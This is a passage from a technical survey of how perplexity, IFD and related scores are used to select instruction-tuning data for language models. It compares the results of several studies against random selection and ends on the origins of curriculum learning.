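| Perplexity | 34% | 18% | 3% |
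| LESS | 184% | 98% | 17% |

With the same number of training tokens, and ignoring the compute used for scoring, LESS did best and perplexity came second. When scoring was counted, BM25 and the embedding model gave better results for the same compute at 7 billion parameters, and they were still preferable at 13 billion. At 70 billion, perplexity and LESS did better for budgets above 5% of the data.

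To estimate where the crossover lies, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to the results for each method:

$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|\mathcal D|)}\right)$$

Here $P_0$ is performance before fine-tuning, $\bar P$ is the ceiling, $C(k)$ is the compute needed to score the pool and train on $k$ examples, and $C(|\mathcal D|)$ is the compute needed to train on the full pool. A larger $\lambda$ means the method uses compute more efficiently. The estimate that perplexity becomes worthwhile at a five-to-one size ratio comes from the point where its curve crossed the frontier set by methods that use less compute, at around 35 billion parameters.

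That figure is approximate because they trained no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the crossover could lie anywhere in that range. Oddly, the formula's curve also shows some improvement from scoring alone, before any training, because $C(k)$ includes the scoring cost.

Yin and Rush used the middle perplexity band for MMLU and the highest band for BBH, and they report no test of both bands on one task, so their study offers little evidence about which band to keep. They had also trained the scoring model on a few examples of the target task (285 for MMLU and 69 for BBH), so the highest band contained the examples least like BBH. Shu and colleagues later cited this work for their middle-band baseline, which they applied to a different data pool and other benchmarks.

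### Bands across four domains

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *InstructDiff*, compared low-, middle- and high-perplexity selection on four kinds of instruction data, each with 10,000 examples. They kept 10% of the maths, general and medical examples and 20% of the code. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the maths data and Llama 3 8B on the rest. The scores are averages within each domain, covering five maths tests, two win rates on open-ended requests, three medical exams and five programming benchmarks. The last row shows their own method.

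| Examples used for training | Maths | General requests | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.6 | 0.8 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 27.0 | 5.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.7 | 4.9 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.8 | 5.6 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| All 10,000 | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |
| Lowest entropy difference | 31.6 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 45.1 |

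The lowest-perplexity band did best in maths, the highest in medicine and the middle in code. On general requests, the lowest and highest bands nearly tied and the middle band came last. In medicine, the middle band scored 4 points below random selection and 5 points below the base model. IFD's results were just as uneven. It beat random selection on general requests but lost to it in the other three domains.

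Some of these differences may be noise, because the published tables don't report the variation across repeated runs. The training settings may also favour certain perplexity bands. The maths models trained for three passes in batches of 256, or about a dozen updates for 1,000 examples. In Dang and colleagues' experiments on reasoning answers, familiar text gave most of its benefit early in training, so easy examples may have had an advantage here that would shrink with longer training.

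### The entropy-difference score

Su and colleagues concluded that no fixed perplexity band would work everywhere, so they looked for a score that adapts to the domain. It relies on $H$, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions averaged over the response. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model briefly on a random 10% of the data.
2. Compute the loss and the entropy of every response under the base model and under this warmed-up model.
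3. Discard the tenth of the examples whose loss rose most and the tenth whose loss fell most.
4. From the rest, keep the examples with the lowest $\Delta H = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{warm}}$.

On general and medical data, the warm-up made the model more certain about almost every response, so the method keeps the examples where certainty grew least. On maths data, the warm-up made the model less certain about roughly half of the responses, and the method keeps the examples where uncertainty grew most. Su and colleagues suggest that good maths examples keep several solution paths open, while general examples steer the model towards a standard way of answering. They sometimes describe the rule as picking the smallest absolute change, but the procedure sorts by signed change, which selects different examples in maths.

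Removing the filter on loss lowered the average by 2.6 points in maths, 5.6 in medicine and 4.9 in code. However, the filter also discards some correct examples. For instance, it removed the answer "Late." to a request for the opposite of "early", because the warm-up had raised the loss on that answer by 4.14. The loss probably rose because the warm-up had trained the model towards longer replies.

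The method beat random selection by 3.7 to 9.7 points in the four domains. In medicine, though, simply keeping the responses with the highest entropy under the base model did slightly better than the method, scoring 57.0 against 56.4. The lead over random selection also shrank with larger pools, from 5.8 points to 1.9 with 100,000 maths examples and from 3.7 to 0.8 with 52,000 general examples.

The results also vary between tables. With Qwen 2.5 7B as both the scoring and the target model, the maths average is 31.6 in the main results but 27.9 in a later comparison of scoring models, a gap about as large as the one between the best and worst perplexity bands. In the later comparison, scoring with Llama models gave 25.7 and 26.3, about the same as random selection (25.8), so the warm-up seems to need a model from the same family as the target.

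### PPL-Factory: changing the band with the budget

Zhang and Gross propose that the best perplexity band depends on how much of the data is kept. For maths, they score the reasoning steps and the final answer separately, put both scores on a common scale, and add them with weights of 1 and 0.5. For plain text, they score blocks of 2,048 tokens.

They then treat selection as choosing a distribution of scores. Let $P(s)$ be the distribution of the loss score $s$ in the full dataset and $Q(s)$ the distribution in the subset. Each example has an expected utility $u(s) = r(s) - \gamma c(s)$, its contribution to learning minus a penalty for noise and errors. The best subset maximises

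$$J(Q) = \int u(s)\,Q(s)\,ds \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The KL divergence penalises subsets whose scores are distributed very differently from the full dataset's. The solution is

$$Q^*(s) \;\propto\; P(s)\,e^{u(s)/\lambda}$$

Suppose that easy, mid-range and hard examples each make up a third of a dataset, and that mid-range examples have a utility of 1 and the others 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the best subset is 58% mid-range, 21% easy and 21% hard. With $\lambda = 10$, it is 36% mid-range, 32% easy and 32% hard, which is close to random selection.

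The formula can't identify the best band without values for the utilities, which Zhang and Gross don't measure. It also doesn't account for the limited supply of examples. If a researcher keeps 90% of the dataset in the example above, mid-range examples can make up at most 37% of the subset, so the 58% solution is impossible. Matching the distribution of scores doesn't guarantee coverage of topics, because two unrelated questions can have the same loss.

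PPL-Factory's selection rule came from experiments comparing perplexity bands. When keeping roughly 60% to 90% of the data, it takes the easiest examples, which mainly removes the hardest ones. When keeping less, it takes the examples nearest the median. Below about 30%, it samples at random from a wider middle band to avoid a subset of near-identical examples. The published evidence for switching from easy to middle examples comes from WikiText, two collections of Wikipedia articles that contain no instructions.

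Zhang and Gross fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 10%, 20% and 30% of four datasets. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model size and percentage, calculated from the paper's individual figures. Higher accuracy and lower perplexity are better.

| Examples kept | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
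| Random | 54.9 | 27.6 | 8.24 | 7.20 |
| Nearest the median | 53.8 | 25.6 | 8.31 | 7.20 |
| Highest perplexity | 51.6 | 27.6 | 8.23 | 7.27 |
| PPL-Factory | 56.2 | 29.0 | 8.15 | 7.16 |
| Full dataset | 57.7 | 27.6 | 7.45 | 6.83 |

Neither plain perplexity band improved on random selection by more than a very small amount on any of the four datasets. PPL-Factory beat random selection in 17 of the 18 maths settings and all 18 WikiText settings, so its advantage is probably real, but it averages only about 1.3 points on maths and less than 0.1 on WikiText perplexity.

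PPL-Factory's headline claim is that training on 10% of the data beats training on all of it by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on MATH, but this holds only for the 3-billion-parameter model. For that model, a random 10% also beat the full dataset on GSM8K by 0.7 points, so selecting the examples added only 0.2. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.2 points lower on GSM8K with PPL-Factory's 10% than with the full dataset.

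The MATH test has 500 problems, so one problem is worth 0.2 points. Zhang and Gross say they averaged three to five runs, but all 36 subset scores on MATH are multiples of 0.2, as single runs would produce. If the scores come from single runs, a 1.4-point lead is about seven problems. They also report two different GSM8K scores for the 8-billion-parameter model with 10% of the data, 67.25 in one table and 70.24 in another.

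PPL-Factory differs from the plain middle band in both its score and its random sampling, so it is hard to tell why it does better. The sampling probably adds little on maths, where the method draws a 10% subset from a pool of only 20% of the data. The split score helped more when more data was selected. For the 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the combined score beat random selection by 2.8 points with 30% of the data, 0.8 with 20% and 0.4 with 10%.

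PPL-Factory's advantage over random selection was larger at the smallest budgets. With 1% of GSM8K, about 75 problems, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 62.9% with PPL-Factory, 58.1% with random problems and 57.5% without fine-tuning. *Data Whisperer* (2025), a method that uses the model's attention scores, reached 62.6% with 1% of the data and 72.5% with 10%, compared with 70.2% for PPL-Factory at 10%. The 1% it selected had a lower average perplexity than the full dataset on GSM8K and two other tasks, which suggests that easy examples can work at tiny budgets, where PPL-Factory's rule would select the middle. However, GPT-4o mini computed those perplexities, so the examples may not have been easy for the target models.

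### Whether a rule carries over to other data

The table lists the best plain band in each comparison. The last column gives its lead over random selection in the study's own units, which are not comparable between studies.

| Setting | Budget | Best band | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, CommonCrawl (Marion and colleagues) | 10–70% | Middle | Ahead at every budget |
| Pretraining, the Pile (Ankner and colleagues) | 50% | Highest | 1.9 |
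| Pretraining, Dolma (Ankner and colleagues) | 50% | Middle | 1.5 |
| Competition maths (Su and colleagues) | 10% | Lowest | 1.2 |
| General requests (Su and colleagues) | 10% | Lowest and highest, nearly tied | 1.9 and 1.8 |
| Medicine (Su and colleagues) | 10% | Highest | 3.7 |
| Code (Su and colleagues) | 20% | Middle | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (Zhang and Gross) | 10–30% | Middle (lowest not reported) | −1.1 |
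| MATH (Zhang and Gross) | 10–30% | Highest (lowest not reported) | 0.0 |

A rule tuned on a few maths datasets would probably not predict which perplexity band works best elsewhere. At budgets of 10% to 20%, PPL-Factory's rule is to select from the middle of the range. In Su and colleagues' four domains, the middle band was the best of the three only in code, where it beat random selection by half a point. Sampling from a slightly wider middle band would be unlikely to help enough in medicine, where training on the middle band gave worse results than no training.

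The rule doesn't determine which difficulty level works best even within maths. Easy examples gave the best results on one maths dataset, mid-range examples on another and hard examples on a third, although the last two comparisons didn't include easy examples. The studies also differed in their models, training lengths and the text they scored, so it isn't clear which of these differences changed the result.

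Other experiments suggest that the dataset is one important factor. *Task--Specificity Score* (2026) compared selection methods on budgets from 5% to 100% and found that the best one depended on both the model and the dataset. Pandia and colleagues tested five difficulty scores on three question-answering datasets and found that the best score changed with the dataset but was the same for both of their models. In the pretraining experiments, the perplexity band that worked best for a 1-billion-parameter model also improved a 3-billion-parameter model on the same collection, but the best band changed between collections.

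A small pilot on the intended data is therefore likely to guide a developer better than a rule based on GSM8K results. The pilot would train a small model from the target model's family on each of the three bands and on a random subset. The random subset is essential because, on GSM8K, a developer who compared only the middle and highest bands would have chosen the middle one, which did worse than random selection.

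## Comparisons with random selection

Designers usually test a new selection rule on pools, budgets and benchmarks they chose themselves. Since 2024, several other groups have tested these rules in new settings against random subsets of the same size. In these tests, selecting by high perplexity or high IFD seldom beat random selection, and in large mixed pools it often scored several points lower.

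### Rankings that change with the budget and the benchmark

Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from one of four datasets: Dolly (15,000 examples), Alpaca (52,000), a sample of FLAN (88,000) and Evol (196,000), whose instructions ChatGPT had rewritten. They selected the examples with the highest IFD, the longest responses or the best ratings from GPT-3.5, or used DEITA, which rates examples with a specially trained model and skips any that closely resemble those already chosen. For each dataset and number of examples, they also drew three random subsets.

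On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on randomly selected data, and the win rate included a correction for answer length. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best of the four rules with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller budget would have misled a developer choosing a rule for the larger one.

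Part of that reversal is probably noise. Any two sets of 10,000 examples from Dolly's 15,000 share at least 5,000, so the models trained on much the same data. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of the AlpacaEval instructions, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points in a win rate near 50%.

The results also varied by benchmark. Random subsets gave the worst results on MMLU but were competitive on an average of seven knowledge and reasoning tests. The MMLU differences were small. With 1,000 examples, the IFD, length and GPT-3.5 selections all scored between 34.3% and 35.4%, regardless of the source dataset. Results on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count, had almost no correlation with AlpacaEval win rates. At the largest budget, the correlation was close to negative. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model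 can recognise the better of two answers, every subset did worse than the full dataset.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew "strict random" subsets, from which they excluded every example that any of the four rules had picked. These did worse than the other subsets in most tests, so some of the examples that the rules pick must be useful. (On Dolly this baseline can't have worked as described at the largest budget, because removing one rule's 10,000 picks leaves only about 5,000 examples.)

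### Selection can cost more than training on everything

Diddee and Ippolito also timed each rule on a rented machine with eight GPUs. The table compares the cost of selection, in US dollars, with the cost of training on the whole dataset.

| Dataset | IFD | DEITA | GPT-3.5 ratings | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evol | 427 | 130 | 50 | 216 |
| FLAN | 188 | 57 | 21 | 29 |
| Alpaca | 111 | 34 | 13 | 16 |
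| Dolly | 32 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

Selecting by IFD cost two to seven times as much as training on the full dataset. Selecting fewer examples doesn't reduce the selection cost, because the whole pool still has to be scored.

Much of that cost comes from slow software. Diddee and Ippolito trained for three passes over the data, so IFD's two forward passes per example should take less than a quarter of the compute of full training. In practice, computing the losses took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples. DEITA's scorer took 120 minutes per 1,000 examples until they moved it to a faster inference library, which cut the time to 2 minutes. The dollar figures are a fair estimate of what someone would pay to run the published IFD code. A careful engineer could pay much less, though random selection would still be free.

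### Pools of a million examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used pools closer in size to those of commercial developers. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources. WildChat has a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and they kept the English ones, about 440,000. They tested six rules that don't need a stronger model to rate the data. They selected 10,000 examples with each rule and compared the results with five random draws. The table averages scores on BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and two versions of IFEval.

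| Examples used for training | OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | WildChat, Llama 3 8B | WildChat, Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five draws | 53.0 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| Random, worst and best draw | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Highest IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| Highest total loss | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| Chosen by length within clusters | 56.2 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
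| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

In three of the four settings, the IFD subset did worse than the worst random draw. Much of the shortfall on OpenHermes came from single benchmarks. For instance, Qwen2's MMLU accuracy was 56.7% after training on high-IFD data and about 68% after training on random data.

Xia and colleagues attributed IFD's weakness to short instructions. The examples IFD selected from OpenHermes had instructions averaging only 42 tokens. A short instruction usually allows many different responses, which pushes the score towards 1.

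Selecting by total loss is a poor test of perplexity because total loss isn't averaged over tokens, so it favours long examples. Its results ranged from well below every random draw on OpenHermes to slightly above the best random draw for Qwen2 on WildChat.

The random draws differed by up to 2.4 points, even though each figure is an average over six scores, so a one-point win over a single random subset is very weak evidence that a rule beats random selection. Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no rule significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. These tests add little to the table because they appear to rank scores from different benchmarks together. Qwen2's scores after training on random data ranged from 33% on IFEval to 83% on GSM8K, a spread that would hide a difference of two or three points between rules.

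In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested data selection on up to 5.8 million examples. Their pool contains all the data considered for training Tulu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, without the usual trimming. Most of it comes from two sources, FLAN and Open Orca, so they added a second random baseline that draws equally from each source. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for Llama 2 7B.

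| Examples used for training | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ (similar to the target tasks) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

High perplexity, middle perplexity and high IFD all scored lower than both random baselines in all three settings. Ivison and colleagues ran each of these selection rules once and each random baseline three times, but gaps of 5 to 12 points are too large for run-to-run noise to explain.

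High perplexity and IFD performed worse when selecting from the larger pool. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million, so the selection from the larger pool probably contained more extreme outliers. A rule that worked on Alpaca could therefore get worse when a developer adds more data to choose from.

The middle band did better on Shu and colleagues' data, nearly matching random selection. They chose from the 30th to the 60th percentile of perplexity in the 2 million examples used to tune Ling 2.0, a Chinese model family. With 70,000 examples, the 16-billion-parameter model averaged 81.87 on four benchmarks, against 82.58 for random selection. With 100,000, it averaged 82.49, against 82.55. The developers had already curated this pool for balance, unlike the Tulu 2 pool, so any filter had less to remove.

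IFD also matched random selection in a smaller pool. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 10% of a 97,500-example mix of maths, code and general requests, and averaged scores on eight benchmarks over three runs.

| Training data | Qwen2 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 56.4 | 30.8 |
| Random 10% | 55.5 | 30.1 |
| Highest IFD, 10% | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| SPICE, 10% | 58.0 | 31.1 |

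On Qwen2, IFD was between 1.9 points below random (on MBPP) and 0.9 above it (on GSM8K). Chang and colleagues describe a baseline that keeps the 10% with the highest perplexity, but their main results leave it out. Their own method uses gradients. It favours examples that add new information about the model's parameters, and it penalises those whose gradients point against the average of the examples already chosen. It beat random selection by 2.5 points on Qwen2 and by 1.0 on Llama 2. (They print its lead over the whole pool on Llama 2 as 1.8 points, but the averages differ by 0.3.)

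### Response length as a rival explanation

Many of the early gains for selected data came from tests in which a judge model compared two answers, and judge models tend to pick the more detailed one. If a rule selects long responses, the fine-tuned model will write longer answers and may win for that reason alone. IFD and learning percentage both tend to select long responses.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested length on its own by training Llama 2 7B on the examples with the longest responses. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models with models trained on random subsets of the same size. The winning score, where 1 means parity, was 1.46 with 1,000 Alpaca examples, 1.36 with 9,000, 1.14 on WizardLM and 1.25 to 1.28 on Dolly. Selecting Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highly gave only 1.10 and 1.16. A model trained on the 1,000 shortest Alpaca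 responses lost nearly every comparison with the full-data model, scoring 0.15.

Shen then checked whether GPT-4 was just favoring longer answers, by reading 50 of the comparisons that the long-response model had won against the full-data model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well, and GPT-4 preferred the winner for its detail. Shen agreed that the detail made these answers more helpful, and found only four cases in which a worse answer had won. When Shen told GPT-4 not to let length influence it, its verdicts matched the earlier ones 94% of the time. This doesn't rule out a length bias, since a judge that couldn't ignore length would also give matching verdicts.

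The long-response model also did better on seven multiple-choice, maths and reasoning tests that involved no judge, averaging 49.9%, compared with 47.9% for the random subset and 47.4% for the base model. Training on long responses therefore seems to improve the model somewhat, as well as raising its scores from a judge that favours length. But when Diddee and Ippolito used a win rate that corrects for length, choosing the longest responses did not consistently beat random selection.

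Ivison and colleagues found the same split within a single model. With 326,000 examples, the IFD model had a win rate of 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random selection and 54.4 for the official Tulu 2 data. On SQuAD, where the right answer is a short phrase from a passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection. The model may have learned to answer at length, or it may have seen too few short question-answering examples.

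Ivison and colleagues favour an explanation based on the source of the data. They report that perplexity leans towards ShareGPT (conversations that users had with ChatGPT) and IFD towards FLAN, but the rest of their explanation only makes sense if the two are swapped. IFD's good results on AlpacaEval fit a preference for ShareGPT, because training on GPT-written text raises that score. High perplexity's very poor results there, with win rates of 2.5 to 5.6, fit a preference for FLAN's terse answers. The effects of source and length are hard to separate, since chat data has long responses and FLAN has short ones.

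Xia and colleagues sorted each pool into clusters and chose examples from each cluster by token count, taking a number proportional to the cluster's size. For Llama 3, this beat the best random draw by 2.2 points on OpenHermes and by 1.2 on WildChat, where it also beat training on the full pool. For Qwen2, it did no better than random selection. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain the most from long texts. Clustering may also have helped by keeping the mix of topics close to the pool's.

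A model trained on the 10,000 longest examples also gets more training than one trained on 10,000 random examples, because its examples contain many more tokens. This takes more compute too. The number of tokens in 10,000 examples depends on the dataset, with an average of 1,142 tokens per example in WildChat and 354 in OpenHermes. Giving both models the same number of tokens would be fairer.

Selecting the longest responses can also perform badly. When Shu and colleagues did this without clusters, the average score with 70,000 examples was 74.2, more than 8 points below random selection, and accuracy on BBH was 57.7%, compared with 78.4%. They truncated every example at 2,048 tokens, so many of the longest responses may have lost their endings, including their final answers.

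A researcher could test how much of IFD's benefit comes from response length by training a second model on random examples with the same length distribution as the IFD subset. If the two models performed equally well, the IFD score would add nothing beyond length.

### Coverage as the reason random selection works

Pandia and colleagues tried to explain why random selection is so hard to beat. They tested five difficulty scores on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with budgets of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%. The table lists the scores and the compute each requires relative to perplexity.

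| Score | Which examples count as hard | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Those with high perplexity | 1 |
| Confidence | Those whose response tokens keep a low probability, averaged over the training passes | 9 |
| Variability | Those whose response probability changes a lot between passes | 9 |
| Variance of gradients | Those whose gradients change a lot between passes | 9 |
| Pointwise usable information | Those where the input helps a fine-tuned model little in predicting the response | 18 |

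All the scores except perplexity require first training a model on the full dataset for three passes, so they cannot save compute on training that model. Pointwise usable information requires this training twice. Like IFD, it compares predictions with and without the input, but it uses two fine-tuned models and sums over the response instead of averaging.

The main tests used three question-answering datasets: Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA (reading comprehension). Pandia and colleagues chose them because fine-tuning raised accuracy by at least 10 points. Among the five scores, variability did best on Social IQa and variance of gradients did best on the other two. Random selection was competitive throughout and often came first. For most methods, including random selection, accuracy had levelled off by half of the data.

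All three datasets are multiple-choice, and Pandia and colleagues graded only the first token of each answer. High perplexity here mostly means that the model gave the correct option a low probability. The model has no style to learn and no long response to write, so these tests provide little evidence about the open-ended requests on which IFD did best.

To explain the results, they measured how well each subset covers its dataset:

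1. They ran every training example through the target model before fine-tuning and kept the internal vector at the last token.
2. They sorted the vectors into $k$ clusters and computed the share of examples in each cluster, once for the full dataset ($P$) and once for the subset ($Q$).
3. They measured the gap between the two sets of shares with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over many values of $k$ and ten random starts:

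$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose a dataset has four clusters of equal size. A subset with 25% of its examples in each cluster has a divergence of 0. A subset with 70% in one cluster and 10% in each of the others has a divergence of 0.11, and a subset drawn entirely from one cluster has a divergence of 0.38. The highest possible value is 0.69.

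Random subsets had the lowest average divergence from the full data on every dataset, with both models and at every budget, as expected from unbiased sampling. Subsets that diverged less tended to produce more accurate models, with a rank correlation between divergence and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90 across all the methods and budgets.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data can't differ much from the full dataset in its proportions, and it also trains a better model than a 1% subset because it is larger. Size alone would therefore produce a strong negative correlation even if coverage had no effect. Comparing methods at a single subset size would avoid this problem. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that coverage causes the gain.

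They tested the idea more directly by building a selection rule from it. To choose 1,000 examples, the rule divides the dataset into 1,000 clusters and draws one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this roughly tied with random selection, though accuracy rose more steadily as more examples were selected. Training on 25% of the data chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it.

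The coverage rule had a better chance of beating random selection on a more varied pool, because a small random sample can easily miss a subject. Pandia and colleagues took 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 data and trained OLMo 2 on subsets of them. They allowed the model ten attempts at each HumanEval problem.

| Benchmark | Rule | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (all data: 62.2) | Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
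| | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| | Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| BBH (all data: 48.5) | Highest perplexity | 11.5 | 47.2 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.3 |
| | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| | Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (all data: 45.9) | Highest perplexity | 6.5 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
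| | Coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |

The coverage rule beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied once and lost three times. Its average lead was 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. Pandia and colleagues conclude that it consistently does better than every other method, but that claim is too strong because at 5% it trailed random selection by nearly 5 points on HumanEval. High-perplexity selection beat random selection in only 4 of the 15 comparisons.

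### Rules that know the target task

The clearest gains over random selection in large pools came from methods that used examples of the target tasks. RDS+, which Ivison and colleagues recommend, takes tens to hundreds of sample questions from each target task and picks the pool examples with the most similar internal vectors. It beat balanced random selection by 3.4 to 9.4 points on the Tulu 2 pool. When the compute for scoring was included, it was more efficient than balanced random selection only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more.

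The benefit of RDS+ depends on the choice of sample questions. With general chat requests instead of questions from the target tasks, RDS+ still beat balanced random selection on the Tulu 2 pool (50.4 against 47.5). On the Tulu 3 pool, RDS+ scored 67.3 with general chat requests and 76.1 with questions from the target tasks, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

Shu and colleagues found that RDS+ was no better than random selection (82.60 against 82.58 with 70,000 examples). They raised its score to 83.96 by "whitening" the vectors, which removes the correlations between their dimensions so that similarity scores discriminate better. By their description, though, the method retrieves examples similar to the test questions, so its lead is an optimistic estimate for a developer who doesn't know what users will ask. Perplexity and IFD don't use this information, so a comparison with them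 reflects knowledge of the target as well as the quality of the score.

### Replies to the negative results

The choice of examples may matter most at very small budgets, where a bad choice also does the most harm. PPL-Factory, which selects from the middle of the perplexity range, had its largest lead over random selection with 1% of GSM8K. With 1% of the Tulu 3 sample, or 500 examples, Pandia and colleagues found that training on the highest-perplexity data gave 11.5% on BBH and 6.5% on HumanEval, against 47.4% and 30.8% for random data. Scores on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option, barely changed, so the model had probably picked up a bad habit of answering, such as stopping too early, rather than lost its knowledge.

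Noise in the pool is a more plausible reason to use a filter instead of random selection. A random subset contains about the same share of faulty examples as the pool, so a good filter should help more when that share is high. IFD had a larger advantage on Alpaca than on the same instructions with better answers by GPT-4. The results of Xia and colleagues are compatible with this. They consider WildChat the noisier of their two pools, and IFD still trailed the random average there, but by only 0.3 and 1.7 points, compared with 4.3 and 3.0 on OpenHermes. However, the pools differ in much besides noise. Nobody in these studies added a known amount of faulty data to a pool and measured how well each rule performed. Work on image classifiers suggests that rules that keep the highest-loss examples would perform worst, because they select the faulty ones.

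Several groups have tried to combine difficulty with diversity, with mixed results. Xia and colleagues sorted OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each. This raised the result for the total-loss rule from 47.6 to 52.5 on Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 on Qwen2. The result for IFD rose from 48.7 to 51.1 on Llama 3 but fell from 55.1 to 54.6 on Qwen2. All of these are below the random averages of 53.0 and 58.1. Pandia and colleagues took the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one, which did not improve results and made them worse at small budgets. They also tested D² Pruning, which balances difficulty and diversity on a graph of the dataset. It was the best method in some settings on Social IQa, but at small budgets on the other two datasets it often did worse than variance of gradients alone.

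The best evidence for combining clustering with difficulty-based selection comes from Mekala and colleagues. Models they trained on hard examples modestly outperformed models trained on random examples from the same clusters. A judge model decided those comparisons, and the hard examples had long responses, so length could account for part of the lead.

Another reply is that difficulty depends on the model, so the scores should come from the target model. Chang and colleagues found some support for this when they used SPICE to select data for Qwen2 7B. The trained model averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks when Qwen2 7B itself scored the data, 66.9 when the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 did, and 66.1 when Llama 2 7B did, compared with 64.7 for a random 10%. The scoring model's family mattered more than its size, although SPICE scores gradients and perplexity might behave differently. But the choice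 of scoring model can't explain most of the results above, because Pandia and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues had already computed perplexity with the model they went on to train.

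## Ordering experiments in translation and text generation

Selection rules based on perplexity or IFD discard most of the data, and in large mixed pools they often did worse than random subsets. A curriculum uses a difficulty score to order the data, so the model eventually trains on all of it. Researchers tested this idea mainly on machine translation between 2017 and 2022. Their models were small and most started from random weights, so the results are more useful as history than as guidance for fine-tuning a large pretrained model. Perplexity-based data selection also developed in translation research.

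### The case for easy examples first

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, started from the observation that people and animals learn better when simple material comes before complex material. They suggested that a neural network might too, because less training time would be wasted on examples it can't use yet, and because easy examples may lead it to a better final solution. Gradient descent on a deep network can settle in a local minimum, where no small adjustment lowers the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Mathematicians sometimes handle such problems by minimising a smoothed version of the function and then gradually restoring the detail. Bengio and colleagues proposed that training on easy examples first works like minimising the smoothed function.

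They also gave a formal definition. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples the model should finally learn from, and let $W_\lambda(z)$ be a weight between 0 and 1 for example $z$ at stage $\lambda$, which runs from 0 to 1. At each stage the model trains on

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

This sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the entropy of $Q_\lambda$ keeps rising, and every weight is 1 at the end. With 100 equally common examples, a curriculum might begin with ten of them (entropy ln 10 ≈ 2.3) and end with all 100 (ln 100 ≈ 4.6). A rule that permanently drops hard examples isn't a curriculum under this definition.

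In one experiment, a small network learning to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart did best when it spent the first 128 of at most 256 training passes on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network that trained on both sets of images throughout made significantly more errors, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

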